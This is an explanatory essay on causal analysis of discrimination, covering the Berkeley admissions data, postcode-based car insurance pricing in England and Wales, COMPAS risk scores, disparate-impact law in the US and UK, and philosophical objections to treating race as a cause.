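More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants. Only 7 percent of the women did.

Judea Pearl treats the question as one about a direct effect. If every woman had kept her choice of department but written "male" on the application form, and departments A to F had then admitted women at the men's rates, the women's overall admission rate would still have been 30 percent. The direct effect, measured from the women's side, is therefore about zero. If women had instead applied to departments in the same proportions as men and still been admitted at the women's rates, about 51 percent would have got in. The effect through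 choice of department is therefore about 21 points, more than the whole gap between men's and women's overall admission rates.

The direct effect can be zero even if some departments treated the sexes differently. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, women would have lost about 34 places in departments A, B, D and F and gained about 34 in departments C and E. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. But in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) point out that an average over departments can in principle hide bias for men in one department and against them in another. They therefore prefer to ask whether sex has an effect in any department.

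### Hidden causes of choice and admission

In an exchange with Bickel, the statistician William Kruskal pointed out that comparing men and women in the same department can mislead if something unrecorded, such as the applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission.

Preparation could be such a factor. Suppose an engineering department admits 60 percent of well-prepared men and 50 percent of well-prepared women, along with 20 percent of other men and 10 percent of other women. Half of the men who apply are well prepared. Women get less encouragement to apply for engineering, so those who do are a more select group, and 75 percent of them are well prepared. The department then admits 40 percent of each sex, although every woman's chance is 10 percentage points lower than that of an equally prepared man.

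Pearl knew of Kruskal's objection, but according to Bhadane and colleagues, later research on fairness largely ignored it. Their graph allows any hidden common cause of department and admission, while assuming that nothing hidden affects both sex and the other variables. They then ask whether the data could have arisen without a direct arrow from sex to admission. If there is no such arrow, the following must hold for every department:

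larger share who apply there and get in + larger share who apply there and are rejected ≤ 1

Each "larger share" is the higher of two figures, one for all men and one for all women. The rule follows from imagining each applicant first as a man and then as a woman. Some people would apply to a given department and be admitted if they were men, and some would apply to it and be rejected if they were women. If sex has no direct effect, nobody can belong to both groups, because the same person applying to the same department would get the same answer either way. The two shares therefore cannot add up to more than the whole population.

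Bhadane and colleagues tested this rule on the six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none broke the rule. This doesn't clear Berkeley of discrimination, because models with discrimination could also have produced the data. The researchers call the question of fairness "undecidable" from the available records.

That conclusion is correct under their assumptions, but the test could not have found discrimination in these data. The highest value of the sum in the table is about 0.32. Even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the highest value would have been only 0.44, in department C, to which 12 percent of the men and 32 percent of the women applied. Without discrimination, such a result would require that everyone would have applied to a different department if they had been the other sex, and would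 have been admitted to the one they would choose as a man but not the one they would choose as a woman. The test allows hidden causes as strange as this, so an analyst who wants an answer has to assume some limit on how strong they could be, or collect data on possible causes such as preparation.

### When a choice is a justification

Even if no department treated women differently, one still has to decide whether the 21-point effect through department is acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues use choice of department as their example of a resolving variable, and many others also treat this path as fair. The usual reason is that applicants choose where to apply.

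*Counterfactual fairness*, a definition proposed by Matt Kusner and colleagues in 2017, does not make this allowance. It requires that the decision would have been the same if the applicant's sex and everything that follows from it had been different. As Bhadane and colleagues show, at Berkeley this implies equal overall admission rates for men and women. Kusner and colleagues added a version for the Berkeley case that exempts chosen paths. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2018) gives a principle for choosing which paths to exempt, which is that decisions should depend as little as possible on factors outside a person's control. On this principle, department is an acceptable mediator to the extent that applicants control it.

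Loftus and colleagues doubt that applicants fully control their choice of department. Applicants have some agency, but they did not choose the society they grew up in, its expectations of women or its shortage of female professors. Bickel and colleagues made the same point in 1975. They cleared the admissions committees as a group of discriminating against women, but concluded that women are "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards fields that are more crowded, less well funded and often worse for their careers. Summaries of their paper often omit this conclusion.

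If a choice is partly free, one might try to divide its effect between social pressure and free choice. Suppose teachers' and parents' expectations account for half the difference between the departments men and women apply to. Without these expectations, the women's application pattern would be halfway towards the men's, and about 41 percent of the women would get in at each department's admission rate for women. About 10 percentage points of the effect would then come from social pressure and about 10 from free choice.

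Nobody has recorded this share, and it may not be well defined. Pressure also shapes preferences, so replacing the arrow from sex to department with two paths, one through pressure and one through preference, would not fully separate them. A woman who was told throughout childhood that physics was for boys may sincerely prefer English, and an analyst can't say how much of that preference is her own without a theory of what makes a preference free. This example shows why Chiappa and Isaac set aside paths that are only partly fair.

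The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning in *Gaston County* is a better way to think about such choices. Some of the county's Black residents had left school early or never enrolled, which was also partly a choice. The Court held them no more responsible than those who had stayed, because inferior schools had given them "little inducement to enter or remain in school". A choice does not excuse an inequality if people made it because their options were unjustly poor. By this standard, a woman who avoids engineering because she expects its professors to mistreat women has a stronger complaint than one who had equally good options and preferred history.

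The admissions committee may still be the wrong target for the complaint. A history department with 20 places can't give a rejected applicant a place in engineering, and favoring women over equally qualified men would be unfair to the men who also chose a crowded field. Schools and engineering departments are better able to change who applies to engineering.

Free choice also justifies only the arrow from sex to department, since applicants don't control the arrow from department to admission. Chiappa and Isaac raise the possibility that a college lowers admission rates in the departments women prefer. This can be unfair to women even if they chose freely. Department F admitted 7 percent of its female applicants and department A admitted 82 percent, partly because F had fewer places per applicant. To judge whether that difference was fair, one would need to know how the university and its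 funders allocated places among departments.

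## Relevance to the decision: postcode, risk and business necessity

A publisher can defend a reading test for proofreaders without saying anything about schools, because the defence concerns only the arrow from literacy to the job offer. The general claim is that a variable is fair to use if it is relevant to the purpose of the decision. "Relevant" can mean at least three things:

1. The variable predicts the outcome that the decision-maker cares about.
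2. The variable causes that outcome, or measures something that does.
3. No other criterion would serve the purpose as well with less unequal effects.

Prediction alone is too weak a standard. If Black borrowers default more often because they earn less, race predicts default, and the standard would allow a lender who doesn't know incomes to use race. Sex helps to predict insurance claims, but Weerts and colleagues explain that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* that using it to set premiums was incompatible with equal treatment. The same objection applies to a postcode that predicts default only because it reveals race, since a lender who uses it is using race indirectly.

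The second standard excludes such proxies but accepts any real cause, even one the decision-maker could easily do without. Under the third, a criterion can lose its justification when a better alternative becomes available. How postcode is judged under these standards differs between hiring, lending and insurance.

### Postcode in hiring and lending

Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, consider an employer who looks at applicants' home addresses and community service. They call address a proxy because an employer can't justify a difference between groups by where people live. They call community service an "explaining variable" because it indicates how suitable someone is for the job. An employer might object that people with long commutes arrive late or leave sooner. If that is true, address passes the first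 two tests, but it still fails the third for most jobs because the employer can ask whether applicants can work the required hours.

A mortgage lender has a better argument for considering the district. It loses money if the borrower stops paying and the house then sells for less than the debt. Income and savings help predict whether the borrower will stop paying, and a valuation gives the house's current price, but the district may help predict the future price. The Federal Housing Administration gave this reason for avoiding Black neighbourhoods in the 1930s.

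If lenders refuse loans in a district, fewer people can buy there and prices fall, which seems to confirm that the district was a bad risk. In the comparison of the two sides of the old mapped lines, house values were lower on the worse-graded side for decades. A postcode can therefore be a real cause of financial risk partly because earlier lenders redlined it. Flood risk is different because refusing loans doesn't increase it, and a lender can measure it without using the postcode as a whole.

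### Car insurance in England and Wales

Car insurance is the strongest case for using postcode to price risk. Thieves may steal a car because of where it is parked, regardless of who owns it, and busy roads cause accidents even among careful drivers.

In March 2022 the British charity Citizens Advice reported an "ethnicity penalty" in car insurance. Its researchers obtained 649 quotes for six invented customers at eight postcodes, keeping most details the same, such as the car, job and claims history. Quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes where more than half of the residents were people of colour. White residents of those postcodes faced the higher prices too, but the charity estimated that 26 percent of people of colour in England lived in such areas, compared with 2 percent of white people.

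Comparing quotes for the same customer at different addresses gives good evidence that insurers use postcode, but it doesn't show why they charge more in some places. The charity checked crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density, and concluded that these could not explain the difference, but eight postcodes are too few to separate the effects of four factors and ethnicity. BBC Verify later ran a similar test with 6,000 addresses and, according to Motor Finance Online, also found higher prices for minorities where accident and crime levels were similar.

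The Association of British Insurers replied that its members never use ethnicity. In The Independent's *Motorists paying 'ethnicity penalty' for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, the association's director of general insurance policy says that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode pay the same premium, all else being equal. This answers a charge of direct discrimination, but not one of indirect discrimination.

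The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, had much better data. In December 2025, its staff members Barakov, Barrett and colleagues published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*. They started with 12.6 million records from insurers covering 57 percent of the market and kept 6.1 million policies after quality checks. Insurers don't record ethnicity, so the researchers used the census to find the share of minority residents in each customer's local area, which typically has 1,000 to 3,000 residents.

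For each policy they also had the *expected claims cost*, the insurer's forecast of what it would pay out. They compared premiums after adjusting for this forecast, the customer's age, whether the area was urban or rural, and details of the policy and insurer. The last column below shows how much more customers paid than the model predicted for an otherwise similar area with only white residents.

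| Area | Minority residents | Average premium | Unexplained difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Without the adjustments, the difference for Luton was almost £300. The FCA concluded that risk explains most of the gap.

Citizens Advice and the FCA measured different things. In 2024 Citizens Advice estimated a gap of £307 among people who came to it for help with debt, after adjusting for gender, age, income and disability. It did not adjust for location or claims, so its figure includes the path Ethnicity → Area → Risk → Premium. The FCA's adjustment removes this path, in effect treating expected claims as a resolving variable. Both figures could be correct, and the choice between them depends on whether insurers may charge for the risk of an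 area.

The FCA's result also depends on the insurers' forecasts. If insurers overestimated the cost of claims in minority areas, adjusting for their estimates would hide the overcharge. Barakov and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with the claims that insurers paid. Forecasts exceeded payments by roughly the same amount across 90 percent of areas, which is some evidence against a large hidden overcharge. The gap was slightly larger in the remaining areas, where almost half or more of the residents belonged to minorities, mostly because of a few extreme values. The evidence is therefore weakest for the areas with the most minority residents. Payments were also missing or zero for 53 percent of policies, so the researchers couldn't repeat the main analysis with payments in place of forecasts.

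The unexplained £28 could have causes other than discrimination. In *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, Reynolds, the FCA's director of competition, mentions motoring convictions, overheads and uncertainty about risk. Plečko and Bareinboim would allow a difference through a permitted path only if it is no larger than the difference in the real outcome. Under that rule, insurers may pass on the higher cost of claims in Luton but must explain the £28.

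Citizens Advice has since accepted much of the FCA's finding. In a letter to members of Parliament, quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up, dated 6 July 2026* (2026), the charity agrees that risk pricing largely explains the differences. Its remaining complaint is that nobody acted to help people who face high prices. It had proposed vouchers for low-income households, which would leave insurers free to price risk and make the public bear some of the cost.

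### Separating the place from its residents

A single postcode can carry information about both a place and the people who live there. Suppose theft costs an insurer £120 a year per car in a district called East and £40 in West, whoever owns the car. Accidents cost £300 a year for high-mileage drivers and £200 for others. In East 70 percent of drivers have high mileage, and in West 30 percent do. An insurer that knows only postcodes charges the average cost:

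- East: £120 + £270 = £390
- West: £40 + £230 = £270

Of the £120 difference, £80 comes from the place and £40 from its residents' mileage. If the insurer records mileage, a low-mileage driver in East pays £320 instead of £390, and the weight on postcode falls to £80. An auditor can then use a test like Huang and Hooker's to check whether postcode is still a proxy for ethnicity. The auditor can also follow drivers who move house. If the same people make more theft claims after moving to East, the place is probably the cause.

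Measuring risk better doesn't necessarily reduce the price gap between groups. Suppose 80 percent of minority drivers and 20 percent of white drivers live in East, and both groups drive equally far within each district. Minority drivers pay £72 more on average whether the insurer knows only postcodes or also knows mileage. Knowing mileage makes individual prices more accurate, but it would shrink the gap only if minority drivers drove less than white drivers in the same district.

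Banning postcode would reduce the gap but raise some drivers' premiums. If the districts have equal numbers of drivers and the insurer refits its prices using mileage alone, it charges £396 for high mileage and £264 for low, and the gap falls to about £32. But a high-mileage driver in West pays £396 instead of £340, although her risk is the same. Mileage also becomes a partial proxy for district, since high-mileage drivers are more likely to live where theft is common.

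A regulator can instead limit how much postcode counts. California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires car insurers to give more weight to driving record, mileage and experience than to other factors such as location. The FCA also has powers to limit the risk factors that insurers use, according to Financial Institutions News. Even where the risk is real, such limits make sense if people in safer districts should share the cost of crime elsewhere.

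### When the recorded outcome is biased

All three standards assume that the outcome in the data is the one that matters. This is nearly true for an insurer, because it pays the claims. A court that uses COMPAS wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data show only whether the police caught past defendants reoffending.

Chiappa and Isaac use this difference to reinterpret the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica accused it of bias because its errors fell unequally. Among defendants with no recorded reoffending, it had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. The developer, Equivant, replied that Black and white defendants in the same risk category reoffended at about the same rate. Later researchers showed that a tool generally can't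 meet both standards when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, and here they were 52 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

Chiappa and Isaac consider neither standard appropriate here. Both compare the score with the record, so a tool that predicted the record perfectly would pass both, even if racial bias had affected the record. In their graph, uneven policing of neighbourhoods could produce such bias in two ways. The graph shows race affecting recorded reoffending directly, because neighbourhood is missing from the data, and also affecting prior arrests, which COMPAS uses to predict reoffending.

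A small example shows why prior arrests can predict re-arrest without predicting crime. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each of two districts. In any two-year period, 40 percent of them commit a crime, whatever they did before. Police catch 80 percent of offenders in the heavily patrolled district and 20 percent in the other, so 320 people in the first and 80 in the second acquire an arrest record. In the next two years, police arrest:

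- 109 of the 400 people with a record, or 27 percent
- 291 of the 1,600 people without one, or 18 percent

Everyone was equally likely to commit a crime, so a record predicts re-arrest only because it indicates that someone lives where police make more arrests. Home address would predict re-arrest even better, since police arrest 32 percent of people in one district and 8 percent in the other. If predicting re-arrest were enough to justify using a variable, a court could justify using postcode more easily than past behaviour.

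The third standard fails in the same way. A court that looks for a less unequal alternative will usually compare how accurately each tool predicts re-arrest, so it may reject an alternative that predicts re-arrest less accurately but crime more accurately.

The example is extreme, since real arrest records also contain information about what people did. Chiappa and Isaac present their graph as one possibility and do not estimate how much of the 13-point difference in recorded reoffending comes from policing. An analyst could look separately at crimes that victims usually report, since records of those crimes should depend less on patrols. If the racial difference were much smaller for those crimes, there would be more reason to treat prior arrests as a redlining variable, or at least to count only some kinds of arrest.

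Lending records can have a similar fault. If lenders charge Black borrowers higher interest, some will default because of the higher payments, and a model trained on those defaults will rate Black borrowers as riskier.

### The legal tests

American law on disparate impact combines the second and third standards. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) traces the version for housing to a 2013 rule by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The test has three steps:

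1. The person who complains must show that a particular practice has a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the person who complained can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

Congress wrote a similar test for employment into statute in 1991, building on *Griggs*. The second step puts the burden of proof on the defendant, as Kilbertus and colleagues' sceptic would, and the third returns it to the plaintiff.

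Under EU and British law, the first question is whether the discrimination is direct, because a defendant can hardly ever justify direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues explain that using a neutral-looking criterion can count as direct discrimination if the criterion is "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute. British courts require that the criterion disadvantage only people with that attribute. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people over the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so among people aged 60 to 64 only men had to pay. Postcode rarely meets this condition, since a high premium in Luton also affects white residents there.

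Postcode pricing therefore usually falls under indirect discrimination. *Discriminatory Pricing* (Hann, Lynn and colleagues, 2023) cites section 19 of Britain's Equality Act, under which a policy that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The paper argues that insurers should have to prove this with evidence. Pricing risk is a legitimate aim, but to be proportionate, a policy must also help achieve that aim, be reasonably necessary for it, and not harm the group more than the aim justifies.

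The last condition has no exact equivalent in the American steps. Suppose an insurer starts pricing by street instead of district. This saves the average customer £1 a year but adds £60 to premiums in a few mostly Asian streets, and no other method is as accurate. The insurer would have a good defence under the American test, while a British court could find the harm out of proportion to the benefit.

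| What a court finds about a postcode criterion | American test | EU and British test | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker chose it because of residents' race | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination | Redlining variable |
| It does not serve a legitimate purpose | Fails step 2 | Not justified | Redlining variable |
| A less unequal criterion would work as well | Fails step 3 | Not necessary | Redlining variable while the alternative exists |
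| It is necessary, but the harm far outweighs the benefit | Probably lawful | Disproportionate | Depends on the law |
| It is necessary and the harm is proportionate | Lawful | Lawful | Resolving variable |

The labels apply to a specific use of postcode, not to postcode in general. An insurer might be able to justify using postcode to price theft cover but not to price cover for injuries to other people. An analyst who wanted to follow the law would need to split the premium into these parts before applying the labels.

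### American law in late 2026

In Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, but it can change which rules agencies issue and which cases they bring.

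In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. In January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to delete its own disparate impact rule for housing and leave the question to the courts. In August HUD (2026) proposed to remove disparate impact from its Title VI regulations as well, and reopened the January proposal for comments.

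The most important change for lenders was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) elimination of the "effects test" for discrimination from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had recognised the test since 1977. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that a final rule eliminated it from July 21, 2026. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

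The same rule narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. According to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), this ban had stopped lenders from deliberately keeping branches and advertising out of Black communities. That practice is a form of redlining that loan records can't reveal, because the people it excludes never apply. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the changes on October 29, 2026, the second such suit according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

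Disparate-impact claims remain possible elsewhere. The 1991 statute still allows them in employment. NLIHC, a housing advocacy group, notes that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring them under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages. A rejected mortgage applicant can therefore challenge a postcode rule in court, but with much less chance of help from a federal agency.

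The Justice Department's guidance of July 2025 instead defines a proxy by the intention behind it. It warns recipients of federal money against choosing neutral criteria because of their link with race or sex, or using them to favour or disadvantage a group. One example is recruiting in particular areas mainly because of their racial composition. The definition covers a university that uses postcodes to find more Black applicants, but not a lender whose model learned to mark down Black districts without anyone intending it.

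Some states have moved in the opposite direction. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and specifically from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, use the broad definition of a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one.

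A 2021 Colorado law on insurers' use of outside data and algorithms prohibits disproportionate harm to a protected group that goes beyond the data's reasonable connection with losses and costs. This test resembles Plečko and Bareinboim's limit on a permitted path, and would be a sensible way to judge Luton's £28. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported in September 2026 that California's legislature had passed a bill to strengthen state enforcement in lending and housing. A national lender may therefore face stricter rules in some states than the federal government now applies.

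### The dispute over disparate-impact liability

HUD's August proposal sets out the opponents' legal case. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court read Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, and HUD argues that an agency can't use regulations to prohibit what the statute permits. This is a strong argument about Title VI, but it doesn't settle the meaning of other statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, which the Court has read differently.

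HUD also argues that liability for unequal results leads organisations to discriminate. An organisation may not know that its neutral policy has such results, so to protect itself it must collect data by race, study the results and perhaps adjust them. HUD sees this as pressure towards racial balancing, which the Constitution forbids. It adds that racial categories are often arbitrary, and quotes the executive order's claim that fear of lawsuits keeps employers from using valid tests of skill.

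The pressure is real when the easiest way to equalise results is to use different cut-offs for different races. It is weaker when a company replaces one criterion with another for everyone, as when an insurer uses mileage instead of postcode. Even then, a company that chose mileage because of its racial effects might worry about the Justice Department's view of proxies. HUD's January proposal exaggerates when it says that the old rules presumed discrimination from any difference in outcomes, since the complainant had to identify a practice that caused the difference and the defendant could justify that practice. Still, defending a criterion in court costs money, and a small firm might drop one it could have justified.

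Supporters reply that discrimination in lending persists. Rouzer cites 2023 figures showing that lenders refused mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. As with the New York mortgage study, these figures can't rule out other financial differences. Supporters also stress that the effects test targets only practices without a legitimate business justification. Lehman (2026), in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, calls disparate impact liability an important tool against housing discrimination.

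Trained models give the supporters a better argument. A model can give weight to postcode because its developers left race out, even though none of them wanted to disadvantage anyone. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A lender could therefore discover that its model uses postcode as a proxy for race, keep the model because it is profitable, and argue that it had no discriminatory purpose. Under an effects test, the lender would have to show that it needed to use postcode.

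## Objections to judging discrimination by causal paths

Some philosophers and legal scholars would object to measuring discrimination along causal paths even if everyone agreed on which variables in a loan decision were redlining variables. Several doubt that race causes people's addresses in the way that the arrow from race to postcode implies. Others doubt that race's influence on a decision is what makes it unfair.

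### Causes and parts

Judea Pearl takes his test for employment discrimination from a court ruling, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp.* As quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), the test is whether the employer would have decided differently if only the employee's race had been different. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this test misunderstands race. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. Pearl's test similarly assumes that a person's race could change while everything else about them stayed the same.

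Kohler-Hausmann holds the view, now common among social scientists, that racial categories come from history, not biology. Slavery, immigration law and segregated housing and schools turned certain physical features into marks of status. On this view, skin colour is only a sign of the status, which consists of social arrangements and the meanings people attach to them. She imagines an island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. A visitor could take away a Royal's cape and stick and find that people no longer stepped aside. But the visitor would not yet understand that people had been deferring to rank, because that depends on what being Royal means on the island.

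Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, distinguish causing something from constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break. The rock and the window exist separately, and the throw comes first. Hydrogen and oxygen atoms don't cause a water molecule; they constitute it. If a chemist removes one hydrogen atom, what remains has different properties and is no longer water. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection likewise partly constitute Catholicism. A causal arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass" would imply that all Catholics could go to a synagogue on Saturdays instead and Catholicism would stay the same.

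The arrow would imply this because causal graphs assume *modularity*, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, so an intervention can change one and leave the others alone. Calculating the effect through postcode in the loan graph depends on this assumption, because the analyst gives minority applicants the majority's postcodes and assumes that lenders would otherwise behave as before. But if segregation is part of what race is in America, ending it would also change what lenders associate with being Black. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same point about Berkeley. If equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics, they argue, the subject would no longer be a "male-y thing", and an applicant's sex might affect admissions differently.

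This is a good objection to using path-specific effects to forecast what would happen if a whole society changed, but it has less force when the question is how one lender treats its applicants. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a Catholic can reject the Pope's infallibility and still be a Catholic. Similarly, a Black applicant who moves to a mostly white suburb is still Black, and her move is unlikely to change the lender's rules. The effect through postcode can be read as an average over many such moves, each made while the rest of society stays the same.

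Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also argue that drawing separate arrows obscures what is wrong with discrimination. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and unkind, but it is not like rejecting women. Sex already affects which subjects people study and which careers they expect to have, and earlobes do not. The direct arrow from sex to admission is so objectionable because of the other arrows leaving sex, which the graph treats as separate.

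That explains well why the law protects sex and not earlobes. But it does not show that researchers can't measure the direct effect, because the reason for caring about a quantity need not be part of the quantity. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits with matched applicants can provide evidence of discrimination, but denies that they do so by isolating the effect of race. In her view, they are convincing because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment.

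Kohler-Hausmann's own definition is that an action discriminates if it "acts on or reproduces an aspect of the category" in a morally objectionable way. By this definition, a lender who avoids Black districts is acting on part of what race is. She therefore rejects the usual distinction between discrimination caused by race and discrimination caused by something merely correlated with race. Her view fits the Federal Housing Administration's treatment of Black districts. However, the definition needs a moral theory of which aspects of race a decision-maker may act on, and she deliberately leaves that theory for other work. An analyst who used the definition in place of a graph would still have to choose between postcode and income, and could not say how much of a racial gap each produced.

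### Treating race as a bundle

In 2016 the political scientists Sen and Wasow proposed treating race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of elements such as neighbourhood. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt 2026) explains that researchers can then study one element while holding the rest fixed. If postcode is one of these elements, researchers can measure its effect on a loan without claiming that race causes postcode.

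The drawback of isolating one component of a group identity is that its effect may not be the one people are arguing about. Leavitt cites a French hiring study that sent out applications from people of Senegalese origin and varied only their religion. Employers responded less favorably to the Muslim applicants. But people in the French public debate compare Muslims of North African origin with Christians of European origin, and neither group was in the study.

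Leavitt argues that researchers can measure the effect of the whole bundle too. The effect is defined for the decision-maker, who could read either of two files about different people, so nobody has to imagine a person changing race. Suppose that a prosecutor charges 60 percent of people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, and 40 percent of people arrested on the wealthy Upper East Side, regardless of race. Suppose also that 80 percent of Black arrestees and 10 percent of white arrestees come from Brownsville, and the rest from the Upper East Side. The effect of race then depends on which files the researcher compares:

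- If the Black and white files have the same mix of locations, race has no effect.
- If each group's files have the locations typical of that group, the prosecutor charges 56 percent of Black arrestees and 42 percent of white arrestees, an effect of 14 points.

Whether other attributes are held equal or allowed to vary with ethnicity can change the conclusion of a real study. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment in which Hispanic voters evaluated political candidates. The voters showed no clear preference for Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other attributes were held equal, but they did when those attributes varied with ethnicity.

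Researchers can also use the labels without relying on the disputed arrow. They can hold income fixed as a resolving variable and let postcode vary with race as a redlining variable. For the lender who lowers everyone's chance of approval by 0.2 in a listed postcode, the result is 0.10, the same as the path-specific effect. Leavitt regards the choice of what to hold fixed as a claim about what a racial category is, but for judging a lender, the choice seems to depend more on what the lender can justify using.

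This approach assumes that something other than neighbourhood or criminal record determines who counts as Black. For Leavitt, that is actual or presumed descent, so a white person arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still white. The assumption works for written files, where the researcher controls every detail. It is harder to apply when race means whatever race the decision-maker perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say that this field usually defines the effect of race as the effect of perceived race. But an employer who takes an applicant called Jamal to be Black may also guess that he comes from a poorer district. Many researchers look for signals that change only perceived race. Leavitt thinks they don't have to, because the combined change in the employer's beliefs is a legitimate effect to study.

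Kilbertus and colleagues have a simpler reply, because they intervene on the proxy and not on the protected attribute. A regulator can change the postcode on a loan application and see whether the lender's decision changes. In the example of North and South, the racial gap depended only on the two districts' approval rates and on where each group lived. The regulator can find the approval rates by experiment and count how many people from each group live in each district, without imagining anyone with a different race.

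For a redlining variable, this is the best reply to Kohler-Hausmann, because the label describes how the lender uses the postcode. The reply does not cover every case, though. Changing postcodes won't expose a loan officer who reacts to race directly. Counting where people live also doesn't explain how they came to live there, and Hellman's argument about compounding injustice depends on that explanation.

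*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) raises a different objection to the focus on the protected attribute, which is that no list of an individual's features can capture their surroundings. It proposes modelling those surroundings explicitly. Such a model could record that a neglected district disadvantages its white residents too. This would add information to the loan graph, but a lender's critics would still have to show which of that information the lender had no good reason to use.

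### Jamal's white counterpart

Even if race can be a cause, the comparison with a person of another race may have no definite answer. The philosopher Lily Hu raises this problem in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019). Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at Pomona High School, which in the example is mostly Black. An employer does not call him back. To find out whether the decision was fair, the analyst has to describe Jamal's white counterpart, Greg, and Hu offers three versions of him:

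| White counterpart | School | Grade average | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Pomona | 3.7 | Everything except race stays the same |
| Greg₁ | Pomona | 3.9 | Adjusted for the racial gap at the school |
| Greg₂ | Diamond Ranch, mostly white | 3.82 | Adjusted for the national racial gap |

Suppose the employer calls back everyone with at least 3.8. The first Greg would be rejected like Jamal, so the decision looks fair, but the other two Gregs would get a call. If the cut-off were 3.85, only Greg₁ would get one. Hu adds that the analyst could equally use the statewide gap, or the gap among students in Jamal's year. She thinks causal facts can't settle the choice, because each gap is as real as the others.

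The gaps are all real, but they aren't equally useful for answering the same question. A gap between two groups' averages is not the same as the effect of an unfair path. Suppose that half of the 0.2 gap at Pomona comes from teachers' hostility to Black students and half from differences in parents' income. If the analyst objects only to the hostility, Jamal's counterpart has a 3.8, which isn't one of Hu's three figures. If the analyst also objects to the income differences, the counterpart has a 3.9. The national gap would be a poor guide in both cases, because it includes schools where teachers behave differently.

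Specifying exactly which influence is unfair removes some of the uncertainty, but school records rarely show how much of a gap comes from hostility. The hostility may also have harmed Jamal more or less than the average Black student, and the analyst cannot learn this from data on other students. This is a serious problem for a judgement about Jamal alone, but less so for one about an employer who has assessed thousands of applicants, because that judgement can rely on average effects. Even then, as Weinberger shows, the answer can depend on which group the analyst starts from.

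Another objection is that "if Jamal had been white" describes something impossible, because someone with different parents would not be Jamal. Bernstein argues in *Social Dependence* that such statements can still be informative. In one of her examples, a speaker says that a police stop would have been more frightening for them if they had been Black. People understand this and can give reasons for believing it, whether or not the speaker could have been Black. If she is right, the question about Jamal can be meaningful, but her argument doesn't help to choose between 3.8 and 3.9.

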